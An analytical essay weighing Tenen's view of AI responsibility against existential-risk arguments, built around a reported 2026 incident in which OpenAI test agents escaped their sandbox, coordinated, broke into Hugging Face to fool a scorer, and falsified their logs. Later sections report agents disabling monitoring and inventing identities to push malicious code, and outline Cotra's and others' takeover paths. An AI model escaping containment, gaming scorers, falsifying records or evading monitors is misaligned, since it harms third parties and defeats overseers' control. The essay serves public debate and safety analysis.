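The chapter, "9 Big Ideas for an Effective Conclusion", is also where Tenen comes closest to promising an argument about doom. Samuels quotes his mock advertisement for it, which offers nine ideas that will "totally change your life" and an explanation of why AI will "neither destroy humanity nor solve all its problems". One part is headed "Technology Encodes Politics". The Guardian, however, found politics his weak point, and his treatment of danger shows why someone might think so.

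Tenen concedes that individual AIs "do pose real danger" by aggregating power. He specifies "individual" because he insists that AI is many technologies rather than one, so it makes little sense to call all of them dangerous or safe. A spell-checker and an automated weapon have little in common. He then shifts the emphasis from the machines to their makers. In an example that Szalai reports, he says "Don't do that" to an imagined person who wants to strap a jet engine to a car and see how it fares on the streets of a crowded city.

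This is hard to dispute as a moral judgment, but the example is an easy one. Everybody can foresee what a jet-powered car would do to a crowd, the police could stop the driver, and no rival firm is competing to build a faster one. AI companies stand to make a great deal of money, compete with one another, and disagree with their critics about how large the danger is. Szalai also noticed the difficulty, and wrote that the question of why "Don't do that" seems easy in one realm but not in another "requires more thinking".

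The Tempe case suggests what the missing politics might look like. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require developers to apply before testing automated vehicles and to include a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators. A group of experts would evaluate each application before the state granted a permit. The NTSB also asked the federal road safety regulator to require safety assessments from anyone testing such vehicles on public roads, and to keep evaluating those assessments. Rules like these turn "Don't do that" into a requirement to first get approval from someone who can refuse it.

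Courts can punish a company after a fatal crash, and the prospect of punishment may make other companies more careful. After an extinction there would be no court and nobody to compensate, so anyone who takes that possibility seriously will want AI companies to answer for their plans beforehand. The signatories of the pause letter were asking for roughly this. Tenen's demand for responsibility is compatible with theirs, though he has not said whether he would support a pause.

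His example also assumes that the makers know what they are making, as the man strapping a jet engine to his car does. Uber knew that its system was experimental and had limits, and it still failed to manage the risk. But companies that train large AI models often discover what a model can do only by testing it after they have built it, so "Don't do that" can come too late.

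## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in as a test of both views

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tests of this kind to find out how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It gave tens of thousands of AI agents hacking exercises in a supposedly sealed environment. Some of them got out and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Tenen is not known to have commented on the incident, but it is a better test of his view than any of his own examples, and it doesn't fit his opponents' view perfectly either.

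### What the agents did

The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work on its premises for six days. The investigators took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free AI model use. The records were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so their figures are estimates.

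The agents were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The trouble usually started with agents whose exercise had no solution, a flaw the designers had not intended.

According to METR, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but their written reasoning assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have just submitted their answers. Hugging Face's own investigation suggested instead that the agents wanted to steal the answers, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged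 cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The agents were also well organised. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of the work. Some risked failing their own exercise to get information for the rest. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained small falsifications.

The intrusion lasted about two and a half days and wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR doesn't know why so many ended at once. Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets.

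### The argument for existential risk, step by step

Existential-risk advocates had expected roughly this sort of trouble for years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the starkest version of their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They begin with the point that engineers write an ordinary program line by line but "grow" a modern AI system. A training process adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well enough, and nobody can yet work out from those numbers everything the system will do. Tenen's habit of asking how somebody made a thing leads to the same point, because people made the training process but did not write the behaviour it produced.

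The next step in the argument is that training may produce a goal nobody chose. Bales and colleagues describe a system that researchers trained to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. Different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training, so developers may not find out which goal the system has until circumstances change.

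The next issue is power-seeking. Bales and colleagues point out that even a system whose only goal is to prove theorems could use money, because money buys computing power and research assistants. Bengio argues in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that the ability to understand and control one's environment is useful for so many goals that it naturally becomes an intermediate goal.

Critics have two good replies to this. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argues that only the goals future systems will actually have matter, and that human intentions and training will limit those. The other reply is that advanced AI may not need goals at all. Eric Drexler, who has written at length on this alternative, thinks people could and should build it that way. But a system that pursues a goal over many steps is very useful, which is why AI companies now sell agents.

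Finally, a system that seeks power has to be able to get it. Superintelligence is one way, but Bales and colleagues give two others. Software is easy to copy, so many cooperating systems might manage what one could not. The July agents were a small example of this. People might also hand over control because the systems are useful.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die. The four steps in their argument don't seem to justify that much confidence. If each step had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%. At 50% each, it would be about 6%, which would still be an alarming chance of extinction. Bales and colleagues say that such arguments aim to show that their conclusion is plausible, not prove it, and call the main questions "unsettled".

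The argument requires goal-directed behaviour, which means roughly that a system keeps adjusting what it does until it gets a certain result. Bales and colleagues say explicitly that the argument doesn't assume consciousness, personhood or humanlike beliefs and desires. In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the blogger Goedecke gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that doesn't think but beats nearly everyone. Saying that Stockfish is trying to protect its king explains a move better than saying that it is multiplying numbers.

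Tenen's objection to assigning agency to AI comes closer to this argument than his doubts about machine understanding do. Bengio, though, treats agency as something engineers can put into a system or leave out. He would much prefer them to leave it out, and the safest AI he can imagine has none. He would presumably be glad if every AI system lacked agency, as Tenen describes, but that description is hard to apply to the agents OpenAI was testing in July.

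### Warning shot or engineering failure

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gives her own view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She says that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like" more than half the way to an AI takeover. She fears that agents will establish a hidden foothold inside an AI company, draw later models into it and weaken the monitoring, until they control the company, which by then will have handed most of its work to them. In late August she thought agents would probably be able to take the first of these steps within six months.

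Her figure of "more than half" is a feeling, and the later stages are conjecture. But METR did document hundreds of agents coordinating in harmful ways that no person had ordered. Before this, the standard examples of unwanted goals were mostly things like the shields.

The evidence of power-seeking is more mixed. The agents sought access, information and ways to cover their tracks, but mainly to get a better test score. Cotra adds that they often tried to make the group more capable even when this didn't help with their own exercise, which is more worrying. But several volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs. Advocates usually expect a goal-directed system to protect itself, but an agent working for a group's success may have no reason to.

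Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* is the reading closest to Tenen's. It traces the incident to decisions by people at OpenAI, who turned off the models' safety mechanisms for the test, left an indirect route to the internet open, and did not monitor what happened. They also used 898 exercises, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the exercises the agents discussed. The essay also objects to the phrase "1,200 agents", because about 95% of the agents were copies of a single model, and copies tend to make the same mistake.

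This is a useful correction to the more excited accounts. According to Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the incident as the rise and fall of three agent "civilizations". But the fact that the agents were copies isn't very reassuring. If one copy will attack another company when its task is impossible, so will many others, and anyone with enough computers can make more.

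Axios also quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said that agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". People build flood defences without thinking that water means them harm. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point with dragons. It compares calling the incident a mere engineering failure to saying that dragons will of course burn down the town if you don't chain them properly, which is no argument for keeping dragons.

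The two sides could agree on nearly all the facts of the July break-in and still disagree about the next few years. If it was an ordinary engineering failure, ordinary remedies should work, such as the more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring that OpenAI has since introduced. If the advocates are right, containment will get harder as models improve.

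Some evidence already supports the second possibility. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

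OpenAI was not the only organisation to have this problem. According to *‘Going rogue’* (Ahmed, 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute found that agents powered by an Anthropic model had invented online identities during a test. The agents used these identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer noticed and refused. A careless culture at OpenAI can't be the whole explanation, because this case involved a different company's model and a different organisation's test.

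### Who answers for it

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

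Bonta sounds much like Tenen. In *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wells (2026) quotes Bonta as saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*, quotes his summary of the law: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". Tenen makes the same point with "Don't do that", but Bonta can also ask a judge to enforce it.

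The lawsuit is also a rough test of Tenen's worry that personification hides the people responsible. Ahmed had argued in August that talk of models "going rogue" was convenient for AI companies because it makes human responsibility seem to dissipate. Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI, so he probably thought they influenced the public to some extent. But California still sued the company within four months, despite a great deal of talk about models going rogue.

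His own complaint uses many active verbs for machines. It says the models cheat, conceal their misbehaviour and try to deceive their monitors. To show what a company did wrong, an accuser has to describe what its machine did, as with the crash in Tempe.

Goedecke explains why there is no contradiction here. If some overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, nobody would need to deny that the interns had minds in order to hold the company responsible. The cause of the conduct is a separate question from who must answer for it. The causes include OpenAI's training, the impossible exercises and the messages that agents sent one another. Responsibility still falls on people and companies, as Tenen says it should, but it doesn't follow that the agents' behaviour is unimportant.

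Goedecke goes too far, though, when he calls the two points "entirely unrelated". California argues that the attack was foreseeable, so what OpenAI knew about its models' behaviour is likely to matter in court. If the attack was foreseeable, the people who had warned about uncontrolled agents deserve some credit. OpenAI says that every major laboratory faces the same challenge, and if that is right, the danger comes from the technology as well as from one company's carelessness.

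The financial penalties may be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, roughly the value of the AI use METR needed to investigate one incident. A court could count violations differently, and California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices. A court order to change how OpenAI tests models would probably matter more, since it would apply before the next incident.

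### "It understands like a corporation"

Tenen compares AI to a corporation in a passage, quoted by Open Letters Review, where he also calls it "a talking library, a metaphor, a personification of a chorus". When people say that a company wants something, they don't imagine a giant person with desires, and the comparison is meant to show that they shouldn't imagine one inside a chatbot either.

Bengio uses the same comparison to frighten people. He writes that society would like corporations to provide useful things without doing harm, but nobody can turn that into a precise instruction, so society tells them to maximise profit within the law. Corporations then look for loopholes and lobby to change the law, and some keep polluting because the fine costs less than stopping. The more powerful the corporation, the more loopholes it is likely to find. Similarly, in July OpenAI used a score to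 measure hacking skill, and the agents set about fooling the scorer. Bengio asks readers to imagine something like a corporation that is cleverer than the largest ones and doesn't need people to carry out its actions.

The comparison with a corporation fails here, in a way that should trouble Tenen. A real corporation depends on staff who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or resign, and that dependence is a large part of what keeps it tolerable.

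In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and co-authors base a theory of existential risk on this dependence. They argue that states and economies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, institutions will have less reason to act on what people want, and people will have less power to make them do so. Humanity could permanently lose the ability to change course even if each replacement is voluntary and profitable and no AI rebels or breaks into anything.

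This argument is about labour and institutions and doesn't personify AI, so Tenen's objections to personification don't apply to it. His optimism about work is relevant, though, because Kulveit and co-authors assume that AI could replace people in nearly every role that gives them influence. Tenen expects people to find new things to do, as photographers did when phones acquired good cameras. If he is right, most of the argument fails. His passing remark about photographers may therefore matter more to the dispute about doom than anything he has said about metaphor.

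Some people who warn about AI share Tenen's concern with who holds power. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, counts the use of AI to seize power among the main dangers in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), and he includes AI companies among those who might attempt it. This fits Tenen's concession that AI can aggregate power, though Tenen might question how far to rely on the head of an AI company for a remedy.

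Milton Mueller, a scholar of technology policy, goes further than Tenen. He argued in 2025 that artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can match people at any intellectual task, is a myth. Even if he is right, the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only to be good at hacking and working together. The power-seeking argument doesn't depend on general intelligence either. Bales and colleagues say a system would only have to be highly capable at the tasks useful for gaining power.
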